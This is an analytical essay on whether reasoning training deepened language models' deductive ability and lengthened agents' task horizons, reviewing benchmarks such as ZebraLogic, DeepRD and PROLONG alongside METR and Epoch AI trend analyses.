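Early evidence of a gain from reasoning training came from logic grid puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person drinks. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 generated puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% and R1 solved 78.7%, while the best model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 36.2%.

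The gap was widest on large puzzles. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes can be filled in (N!)^M ways, which is about 8 million for four houses and five attributes. On puzzles with more than 10 billion possible arrangements, Sonnet solved 1% and o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 17%. Solving such puzzles requires making assumptions and abandoning those that fail, so they test search more than deduction depth.

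Lin and colleagues asked every model to write out its reasoning, so the gap does not come only from some models being allowed to write steps. But o1 wrote nearly ten times as many reasoning tokens as other models. The researchers also ran o1 three times and took the best result, which slightly favors it in the comparison. o1 and Sonnet come from different developers, so they differ in much more than reasoning training.

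V3 and R1 are a closer match because they share a base model. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave them lists of links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. On NLGraph-hard, an older collection of such problems, V3 found a correct path 79% of the time and R1 96%, so R1 made about a fifth as many errors. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o scored 75% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 99%. These problems are shallow, with an average lookahead below 2.

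To find where the models fail, Rameshkumar and colleagues built a new test, DeepRD, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches at the starting point. Every model's accuracy eventually collapsed to about zero. The drop came at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, sooner with more branches and later for the reasoning models than for V3 and GPT-4o. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, even o3, the strongest model in the study, found only 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

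The researchers then turned the same networks into deductions with invented words, like the one about Fae, and asked only for the next step. Here the reasoning models began to fail much earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, though still later than the other models. Accuracy levelled off above zero because a model that guesses among B branches is right 1/B of the time. GPT-4o appeared to do best at large lookaheads, but it answered in fewer than ten tokens on average, and Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect it was mostly guessing.

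V3, by contrast, wrote long derivations, including one published example with 29 numbered steps before the answer. Because both models write out steps, writing steps alone doesn't explain R1's advantage, and this pair is better evidence about training than most others. However, Rameshkumar and colleagues used revised versions of both models, from March and May 2025, which may differ in ways other than reasoning training. V3 also hit its output limit at many difficulty levels, so some of its failures may be unfinished answers.

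R1 rarely reached its output limit, and it wrote less as the lookahead grew, so output limits do not explain its failures. The researchers read 20 cases in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 it had overlooked a link in the list, and in 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start. After the mistake, R1 usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. A problem with a lookahead of 100 and two branches contains at least 201 points, so R1 had many chances to overlook one. On plain chains, every model was nearly perfect when the links appeared in the order needed. Much of the apparent limit on reasoning is therefore difficulty finding the next fact in a long, disordered list.

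### A yes-or-no test with more than half the answers wrong

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, report a much larger difference. In their problems, the model is given a list of equalities between variables and must decide whether two of the variables are equal. The depth is the number of equalities in the shortest chain connecting them. If a = b, b = c and c = d, then a and d are at depth 3.

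With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek's V3.2 was wrong on about 4% of queries at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. A revised R1 was wrong on 0.04% at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7.

V3.2 answered 85% of the yes-or-no questions at depth 3 incorrectly. Random guessing would produce errors only half the time, so this rate must reflect a systematic bias. The bias was toward answering no, since two variables have a depth only if a chain connects them, and the correct answer at every depth is therefore yes.

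Answering yes only when the list states the equality directly would produce this pattern. V3.2 did worst on problems where almost every pair of variables was equal but few of the equalities were stated. With 144 variables, such problems state only about 3.5% of pairs directly, so this rule would give a wrong answer about 95% of the time, and V3.2's highest error rate was above 90%. V3.2 did fail to find the chains, but the rise from 58% to 85% partly measures how strongly it defaults to no. Defaulting to no would score very well on pairs that are not equal.

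V3.2 may also have had to answer without writing any steps. Zheng and colleagues describe the required output as yes or no, and they do not print the full prompts. If V3.2 answered at once, its results match those of the 30-billion-parameter models that fell to chance at depth 2 without written steps. The comparison would then be between V3.2 answering in a single pass and R1 writing a long chain of thought.

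V3.2 is a poor stand-in for a model without reasoning training, because users can switch its thinking on and off. Its highest error rate at 144 variables fell from over 90% with thinking off to about 1% with thinking on. This is strong evidence that thinking before answering matters, but it cannot show what the training contributed. Error rates also vary a lot among the models the study classes as non-reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, peaked at about 22%.

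Spelling out the rules of equality for V3.2 made no clear difference, and worked examples helped only slightly. But describing the variables as points in a network lowered the error rate, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from the wording.

R1 rarely made errors, but its error rate roughly doubled with each extra step between depths 3 and 7. If R1 had the same small chance of a mistake at every step, its error rate would have risen only from 0.04% to about 0.09% over that range. Deeper problems must therefore make each step harder or make mistakes harder to correct. With 200 variables, R1's error rate rose above 10% on the hardest problems, even when it had to answer only one question about each list.

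### Reasoning models from 2026

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* tests eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. Its test, PROLONG, uses Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a set of facts and if-then rules. The model must decide whether a statement can be derived from the program. In half of the questions it can't, because the researchers altered one of the facts needed to derive it.

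Most of the eight models scored close to chance beyond depth 10, and even GPT-5.5 fell to 67% at depth 20. A model would get that score by solving about a third of the problems and guessing on the rest.

The errors were again lopsided. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" for 97 of the 100 provable statements and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. The paper interprets this bias as models effectively giving up when a proof gets too long.

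Ordinary mistakes could produce the same bias. Every rule and fact in a PROLONG program is needed for the proof, so overlooking a single fact makes a provable statement look unprovable. It is much harder to make an unprovable statement look provable by accident. A typical program at depth 10 has 95 rules and 268 facts, so a model that handled each one correctly 99.8% of the time would handle all of them correctly in only 48% of attempts.

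The models also appear not to have attempted the full proof. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times at depth 22, but its reasoning summary named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. The programs at depth 22 are about 62,000 tokens long, so the models could not have written out every step.

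The researchers capped each response at 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. The two Qwen3.5 models often reached the cap, even at depth 10, where the program is only about 2,500 tokens long. Most of the others stopped well short of it. A higher cap would probably help the Qwen3.5 models but might not help a model that already stops early.

In PROLONG, deeper problems also have longer programs, so either could cause the decline. To separate the two, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

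| Depth | Program grows with depth | Program length fixed at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% (133 tokens) | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% (351 tokens) | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% (1,329 tokens) | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% (2,543 tokens) | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to look up a fact. The longer program alone lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and going from depth 0 to depth 10 in the same program lowered it by another 17, so text length and depth both matter. But deeper questions also require more rules and facts in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second drop comes from the length of the longest chain or the total number of steps.

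PROLONG includes only models with reasoning training, so it shows where those models fail but not how much the training helped. It also leaves out the strongest models released since April 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may get considerably further.

### How much of the gain comes from training

Written steps account for much of the improvement on short deductions. Ordinary models struggle from about depth 2 without written steps, while Qwen3 with written steps is reliable to at least depth 6. Models could write out steps before reasoning training existed, so this difference cannot be due entirely to reasoning training.

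The best evidence that training had an effect beyond that of writing out steps is that R1 outperformed V3 even though both wrote out their steps. Training cut errors by about four fifths on shallow problems and increased the lookahead at which performance collapsed. The size of that increase is uncertain because V3's answers were sometimes cut off. It is disputed whether training added this ability or brought out what the base model already had, but the improvement in measured depth is the same either way.

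The two contributions are also hard to separate because reasoning training teaches models to write more. Asking an older model to do more work is a poor substitute for this training. Lin and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers helped very little. Performance still declined on harder puzzles when a model had 128 attempts at each one and needed only one to be right. Models seem to need training before a long chain of thought helps them much.

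However, reinforcement learning does not always deepen deduction. In the experiments with small transformers, the researchers applied GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, to a model that already wrote good proofs, but the model did no better on deeper problems than before. It had learned one narrow task from correct proofs, so it may have had little left to gain from rewards for right answers.

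There is good evidence that reasoning training contributed to the gain in deduction depth. It plausibly accounts for a large share of the gain, since o1 and R1 solved more than twice as many logic puzzles as the best model without such training. But no experiment has compared models that differ only in reasoning training across the full range of depths, so there is no sound estimate of that share.

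### Why no single measure of depth runs from 2023 to 2026

A graph of deduction depth over time, like METR's graph of task horizons, would make it much easier to see when the gains came. The existing tests do not provide one, because their difficulty numbers count different things.

| Test | What the difficulty number counts | Score from guessing | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
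| ZebraLogic | Ways to fill in the grid | Near 0% | Mostly above 10 billion |
| DeepRD, full path | Lookahead | Near 0% | About 100–200 |
| DeepRD, next step | Lookahead | 6–50% | About 16–32 |
| Equality problems | Shortest chain of equalities | 50% | R1 still over 99% accurate at 7 |
| PROLONG | Longest branch of the proof | 50% | Beyond 10 for most, about 20 for GPT-5.5 |

The DeepRD and PROLONG results in this table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that models got worse. A PROLONG problem of depth 20 typically has 1,820 rules and 4,855 facts, all of which are needed to solve it, while a DeepRD path with a lookahead of 100 is one chain among a few distractions.

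A problem's deduction depth can depend on which proof is used. In an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, an automated prover found a proof whose longest branch had 12 steps, although a direct proof needed only 8 steps in total.

The tests also cover different generations of models. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, two of the standard tests before reasoning models, stopped at about five steps. The models in PROLONG were nearly perfect on its shallowest problems, so the older tests can no longer separate the best models, and nobody has published PROLONG scores for the models of 2023. NLGraph-hard covers both periods, but its scoring changed: the older model only had to say whether a path existed, while V3 and R1 had to produce the path.

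Researchers could build a comparable series of deduction-depth measurements by running old and new models on the same problems, with the same wording and output limit. Tests that give a model a plan and count how many steps it can carry out are easier to compare, but they don't measure whether it can find the steps itself. Researchers cannot yet check whether task horizons rose with deduction depth or after it, as they should have if deeper deduction lengthened them.

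## How longer reasoning could lengthen agent tasks

Reasoning training could help agents in three ways. A model that thinks before it acts may get more steps right in each turn (one exchange between the model and its scaffold), choose better plans, and be less likely to compound its earlier mistakes. Any of these would lengthen the task horizon, but the evidence for them is uneven.

### What METR saw in agents' runs

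Kwa and colleagues think horizons grew up to early 2025 mainly because agents became more reliable and got better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. They base this view on reading records of agents at work, not on experiments.

In one run, GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash in a Python file and stopped after many failed attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a series of bad edits to a file, but then rewrote it correctly from scratch. Asked about the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o considered only buildings completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older ones.

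Of these improvements, only the last involves a reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no reasoning training, and Kwa and colleagues date the better recovery from mistakes to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released before o1. Reasoning training may have further helped agents recover from mistakes, but they were already getting better at this before o1.

The drop in repeated actions between GPT-4 and o1 has a similar problem, because METR ran the two models in different scaffolds, and o1's would discourage repetition in any model. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and its scaffold ran it. Because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with responding to feedback, METR had it propose six commands at each step. For variety, o1 proposed three of them without regard to its current plan. It then rated all six, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest rating.

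The same failure counts show no clear improvement in planning. Poor plans or tool choices caused 4 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 6 of o1's 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, though the tasks o1 failed were harder.

### How small gains in accuracy compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. It then completes H steps with probability p^H, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

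H = ln s / ln p

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show how much small improvements can matter. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, that rises to about 138 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point, even though the agent could finish tasks twice as long. So if reasoning makes each step even slightly more reliable, it could greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

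Agent work breaks both of the formula's main assumptions. Agents correct some of their errors, and an agent with 99% accuracy per step that fixed half of its errors would also reach about 138 steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from an average of 72% of their errors in successful runs and 38% in failed ones. Some of that gap may exist because errors on easier tasks are easier to fix.

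It is harder to tell whether accuracy stays constant during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human time instead of steps. A constant failure rate per minute fit about as well as METR's own curve. Ord withdrew this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a newer analysis had found that failure rates fell as tasks went on. Newer models failed less often throughout a task, but their failure rate fell during the task at about the same speed as that of older models. This looks like evidence that models improved by making fewer errors throughout a task, rather than by getting better at stopping errors from building up.

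However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a rate that gives the agent a 50% chance of success at 10 minutes, and the other half have a rate that gives it a 50% chance at 100 minutes. The agent will complete about 25% of 100-minute tasks and 12.5% of 200-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant rate, doubling the length would cut success from 25% to about 6%. The failure rate appears to fall only because nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Even a failure rate that rises within every task could produce METR's curves.

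Zhao therefore tested individual steps, using a chain of arithmetic in which each step needs the result of the last. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Another reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, did 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, doubling the length of the number lists in the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for twice as many steps lowered it by only about 1. So even with thinking, accuracy on a given step depends on the length of the task around it, and much of the difficulty comes from having more text to handle.

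The formula is still a reasonable approximation for many tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three simple curves on 36 combinations of model and task, and the curve for a constant error rate fit best in 28. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly at some length.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a plan a model can carry out, regardless of whether it could have devised the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, the model received one or more of these words and had to add their values to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), it becomes −39. The list of words is the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge required, so the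 model can only go wrong in carrying out the steps.

When the models were given one word per turn and wrote out no reasoning, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The models did very well when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. They struggled to keep track of the total while doing both.

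Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. When they had to answer at once, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled no more than about six. Among models that reasoned first, R1 handled over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

The gap between V3 and R1 does not isolate the effect of reasoning training here, because V3 had to answer without writing any steps, and ordinary chain of thought also let models handle many more words per turn. The benefit seems to depend on writing steps that build on one another, as well as on the amount of computation. Gemma3-12B improved only slightly when the researchers took a majority vote over many short answers that used a similar number of tokens in total.

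### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

When models answered without thinking, their accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on. Longer text might be harder to handle, or a model might make more mistakes because it can see the ones it has already made. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

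When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation had little effect on their accuracy. Accuracy fell as more of the earlier answers were wrong, in the largest models as well as the small ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It may be a side effect of pretraining, since text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

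Earlier mistakes did not make Qwen3 models less accurate when thinking was turned on. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Something similar happens when small models use tools. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After a model made a failed call and saw the result, it became more likely to repeat that exact call. Replacing the text of the failed call with a description of the error removed 76% of this effect, so most of it came from having the call's exact text in the context. Self-conditioning could therefore help explain why GPT-4 so often repeated failed actions in METR's runs, although GPT-4 is far more capable than any of these six models.

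Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed runs on more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These figures are rough because an agent may also repeat itself when it can't find a better action.

### Why thinking might protect a model from its mistakes

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the Qwen3 result. One is that reinforcement learning may make a model aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The other is that the standard setup deletes Qwen3's thinking from earlier turns, so the model may work out each turn afresh. If deletion is the reason, a developer could get much of the benefit without reasoning training.

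Some evidence supports an effect of deletion. The models' thinking did not refer back to their earlier answers, and a non-thinking model stayed accurate for longer when the researchers showed it only its most recent turns. Some evidence also supports an effect of training, because Gemma3 models that wrote an ordinary chain of thought still made more mistakes when their context contained earlier mistakes. But these models also had their earlier chains of thought in context, since without them they stopped writing new ones. They therefore differed from the Qwen3 models in both training and deletion, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

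*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested the effects of thinking and of keeping earlier thinking separately. The agent has to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. During the task, it learns that a file's lock has changed but not whether the file is now locked, so it must work this out from the history. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With thinking, it did so in 1.4% to 2.3%, and deleting its earlier thinking made little difference. In episodes twice as long, it broke the rule in 1.7% of attempts when its earlier thinking was kept and 4.6% when it was deleted.

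*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also found that Qwen3 models did about 3–5% better on a test of tool use over many turns when they kept their earlier thinking. Deleting earlier thinking is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that thinking helps agents. Deletion could still help a model whose earlier thinking was wrong, but neither experiment tested this directly.

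Mouseli and Moayedi switched thinking on and off in a model that had already received reasoning training, so their result, like the earlier one for V3.2, does not show how much the training contributed.

The protection is also incomplete. In some of their tests, the agent's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without thinking and 21 of 75 with thinking. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the context reduced the performance of strong models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so the Qwen3 result on running totals probably does not hold for reasoning models in general.

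### From running totals to agent work

Sinha and colleagues show that thinking can greatly lengthen the series of steps a model carries out correctly. How much this helps an agent on METR's tasks is much less clear, because the agent can run Python. A short program would compute the running total perfectly, so an agent gains little from being able to do 2,176 additions by itself. Keeping track of a changing situation is probably a more useful skill, and it was also the hard part of the running total.

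The task also has no environment for a mistake to damage. Every word stays in view, so a model can recompute the total from the beginning and ignore its earlier answers. An agent that deletes the wrong file can't get it back by reasoning again from the start. But a real environment also produces error messages and failed tests, which can reveal mistakes the model would otherwise have missed. The running-total task has neither lasting damage nor this feedback, so it could make long tasks look either easier or harder than they are.

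Another weakness is that addition does not have to be done in order. In theory, a transformer could learn to add a long list of numbers in a single pass, so the limit of about six steps without written reasoning may not be permanent. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two-by-two matrices, whose products are generally believed to require more sequential work. Without written steps, the models could not multiply even two matrices. Thinking helped a great deal here too, so its benefit is not specific to addition.

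The researchers supplied the plan, so the experiment provides no evidence that reasoning improves planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents reasoning one step at a time made short-sighted early choices and rarely recovered from them. Agents that explicitly looked ahead and compared whole courses of action did recover. Reasoning models are better than earlier models at finding proofs, which also requires looking ahead, but this improvement has not clearly carried over to planning by agents.

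None of these experiments can show that reasoning training caused the rise in METR's horizons, because other changes could also have helped models carry out longer tasks. In the running-total task, larger models lasted for more turns even without thinking, so larger pretraining runs could have produced some of the gain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that horizons may have grown faster since 2024 because developers used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents.

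Comparing V3 and R1 gives a rough check on how much of the benefit carries over to agent tasks. In a single turn, R1 with thinking carried out more than 16 times as many steps as V3 without it. If task horizons grew in proportion, R1's would be about four doublings longer than V3's.

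## When the task-horizon trend steepened

The actual gap is far smaller. METR estimates task horizons of about 18 minutes for V3 and 27 minutes for R1, roughly half a doubling, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. One pair of models with wide error ranges is weak evidence either way. But METR has measured more than 30 models released since 2019. If reasoning training lengthens task horizons, growth should have sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

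### METR's trend and its revisions

METR first estimated that task horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold each year. It found that exponential growth fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. That comparison covered models only up to March 2025, so it included very few reasoning models.

Later estimates are faster. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By these figures, growth was 14% faster than the historical rate in 2024 and 56% faster in 2025, so most of the change came after the first reasoning models. (Newsroom America describes METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but that is close to the recent pace, not to METR's original estimate for the whole period.)

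In early 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which applies the same method to a larger set of tasks. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones. It puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). It also notes that METR's estimates of the pace of progress rose sharply with this revision, so the measured pace depends partly on which tasks are included.

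In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty on extreme curves that tends to flatten the fitted curve of success against task length. When a model passes almost every task, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so too strong a penalty would lengthen the estimated horizons of the best models most. Such an error can change the slope of the trend as well as its height.

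In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) helps explain why. Its task set has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. The evidence for faster growth therefore comes mainly from models released before the spring of 2026.

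Measuring tasks in human minutes also affects when growth seems to speed up. Fithian found that tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for models. The longest horizon grew from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, all within this range, and has since grown beyond it. If we measured ability instead of minutes, progress in 2023 and most of 2024 would look slower than it does on METR's graph, and the speed-up would look larger and come later, closer to the arrival of reasoning models.

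Errors in the human times are less of a problem for the trend. Accounting for failed human attempts, for example, raises horizons by 28–47%, but ErnestScribbler found that such changes barely affect the doubling time. One possible bias remains untested. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and METR's trend would understate recent growth.

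### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether growth changed when reasoning models arrived. It covers four measures:

- METR's task horizon (version 1.1), on a logarithmic scale.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.
- An index of mathematical ability built from several tests, including MATH, a mock AIME and the much harder FrontierMath.
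- An index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that may bend once, and five curves that speed up smoothly. More flexible curves usually fit past data better, even when they predict future results poorly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date and measured how well it predicted the results of the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one result and repeated the test. For METR's series, the first cutoff was in January 2024.

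Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. This result broadly held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, such as using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But some smooth curves also predicted well on each measure, so progress may have been speeding up gradually, without any particular event in 2024.

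Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that happened within a few months. Developers increased test-time computation, used more reinforcement learning in post-training and released models that wrote long chains of thought. Any of these changes could have steepened the trend.

Release date also confounds the comparison, because nearly all the early models are on the non-reasoning line and nearly all the recent ones are on the reasoning line. In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI classifies every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, along with only seven earlier ones. The two groups overlap for less than six months. Any lasting change developers made around that time would produce a similar pair of lines.

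The update found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among other models. The trend line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points higher when the first of them came out, which is almost nine months of progress at the slower rate.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same week of April 2025, so comparing them holds the release date and developer constant. GPT-4.1, which does not think at length before it answers, scored 137.5, near the line for non-reasoning models, which would have reached about 136.4 by then. The reasoning model o3 scored 147.1, slightly above its own line at 145.7. Epoch AI did not use GPT-4.1 to fit either line because that model did not set a record. The gap between the two models is large, but the comparison can't separate the effect of o3's training from that of its longer thinking, and OpenAI may have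 put less effort into GPT-4.1.

If reasoning training makes the line steeper, growth should slow when developers can no longer expand that training so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* predicts this slowdown for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computation. Until then, developers can increase it much faster than their total spending. The ECI does not yet offer a clear test. The reasoning line stayed straight until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and no model had beaten that score by September 1, but a three-month gap is not unusual. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which suggests that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. An effect of that size could hide a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning.

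### Where growth did not speed up

Of Epoch AI's four measures, only WeirdML showed no sign of faster growth, and a single straight line predicted its results best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on work under such limits.

This result counts somewhat against reasoning training as a general cause. A model can think before each of its five attempts, so better reasoning ought to help on WeirdML too. If the cause is practice on similar tasks, training on agent tasks is a better explanation than reasoning training on mathematics. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change in slope.

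The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI cautions that models may not have made the same gain in other kinds of work. METR's update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that help examine whether they have. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

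In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

These results describe how good models are now, not how fast they have improved. Models could be improving at judgment just as quickly as at coding, from a much lower starting point. To find out whether reasoning models sped up progress only on checkable work, METR would need to give the same judgment tasks to models from 2023 and 2024.

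### Estimates that put the break too early

The steeper growth may have started before there were any reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to ECI data up to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on April 8, 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview about five months later, on September 12.

Epoch AI repeated the fit on randomly resampled data to see how much the answer varied. The 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before o1-preview's release. The same method applied to METR's series put the break in October 2024, when growth became 40% faster.

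METR's data can also produce an earlier date for the break. Refitting the two segments thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models, gives a median break in late April 2024, and half of the breaks fall between late February and early May. However, fitting separate lines to the models with and without a built-in chain of thought favors the reasoning explanation, as it does in Epoch AI's work.

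The date when the trend steepened is much less certain than an estimate like "April 2024" makes it look. If the trend did steepen that month, the release of reasoning models cannot have started the change.

Suppose five models come out a year apart, and task horizons double twice a year until year 2 and three times a year after that. Measured in doublings from the first model, the true horizons are 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10, and the break in year 2 is obvious. Suppose the test then overestimates the third model's horizon by half a doubling, or about 41%, so its measured value is 4.5 instead of 4. The table shows the best fit for each of three possible break years.

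| Year | Measured horizon | Fit with break in year 1 | Fit with break in year 2 | Fit with break in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.55 | 4.36 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.20 | 7.14 | 6.90 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.85 | 9.93 | 10.00 |

All three fits are within 0.2 doublings of every measurement. A single error, smaller than those common in METR's estimates, has made it impossible to tell which year the trend steepened. More models or a sharper change in slope would make the year easier to identify.

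METR has more data than this, but its estimates are less precise, often uncertain by a full doubling in either direction. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, moving the break from April to September 2024 would lower all later horizons by only about half a doubling. Small adjustments to the two slopes could offset much of that difference.

The evidence that growth sped up is stronger than the evidence for when it did. In Epoch AI's resampled ECI data, two line segments fit better than a single line in 90% of cases by one standard criterion and in about 80% by a stricter one. Epoch AI did not compare the two segments with a smooth exponential curve in that analysis, so it shows that progress became faster but not whether the change was sudden.

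### How a jump can look like an early break

The ECI estimate may also be too early because the fit's two segments have to meet. If scores jump when reasoning models arrive and then grow faster, a fit that does not allow jumps must steepen before the jump to reach the higher level.

Of the two lines in Epoch AI's September update, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other in September 2024 and rising about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backward, the lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A fit with two connected segments could therefore put the break in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September, so an estimate of April 2024 is compatible with a jump caused by reasoning models.

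This explanation fits METR's series less well, because the series has no obvious jump. METR put o1-preview's horizon at about 22 minutes, between those of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training. The June 2024 version reached about 19 minutes and the October version about 30. If reasoning training lengthened horizons, it did so mainly through the steeper growth after o1-preview.

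Models without reasoning training also improved quickly in 2024. Their best ECI score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year, almost as fast as the trend line for reasoning models. METR's data have a similar pattern. GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes in March 2023 and about 7 minutes for a new version in April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released later, had much longer horizons.

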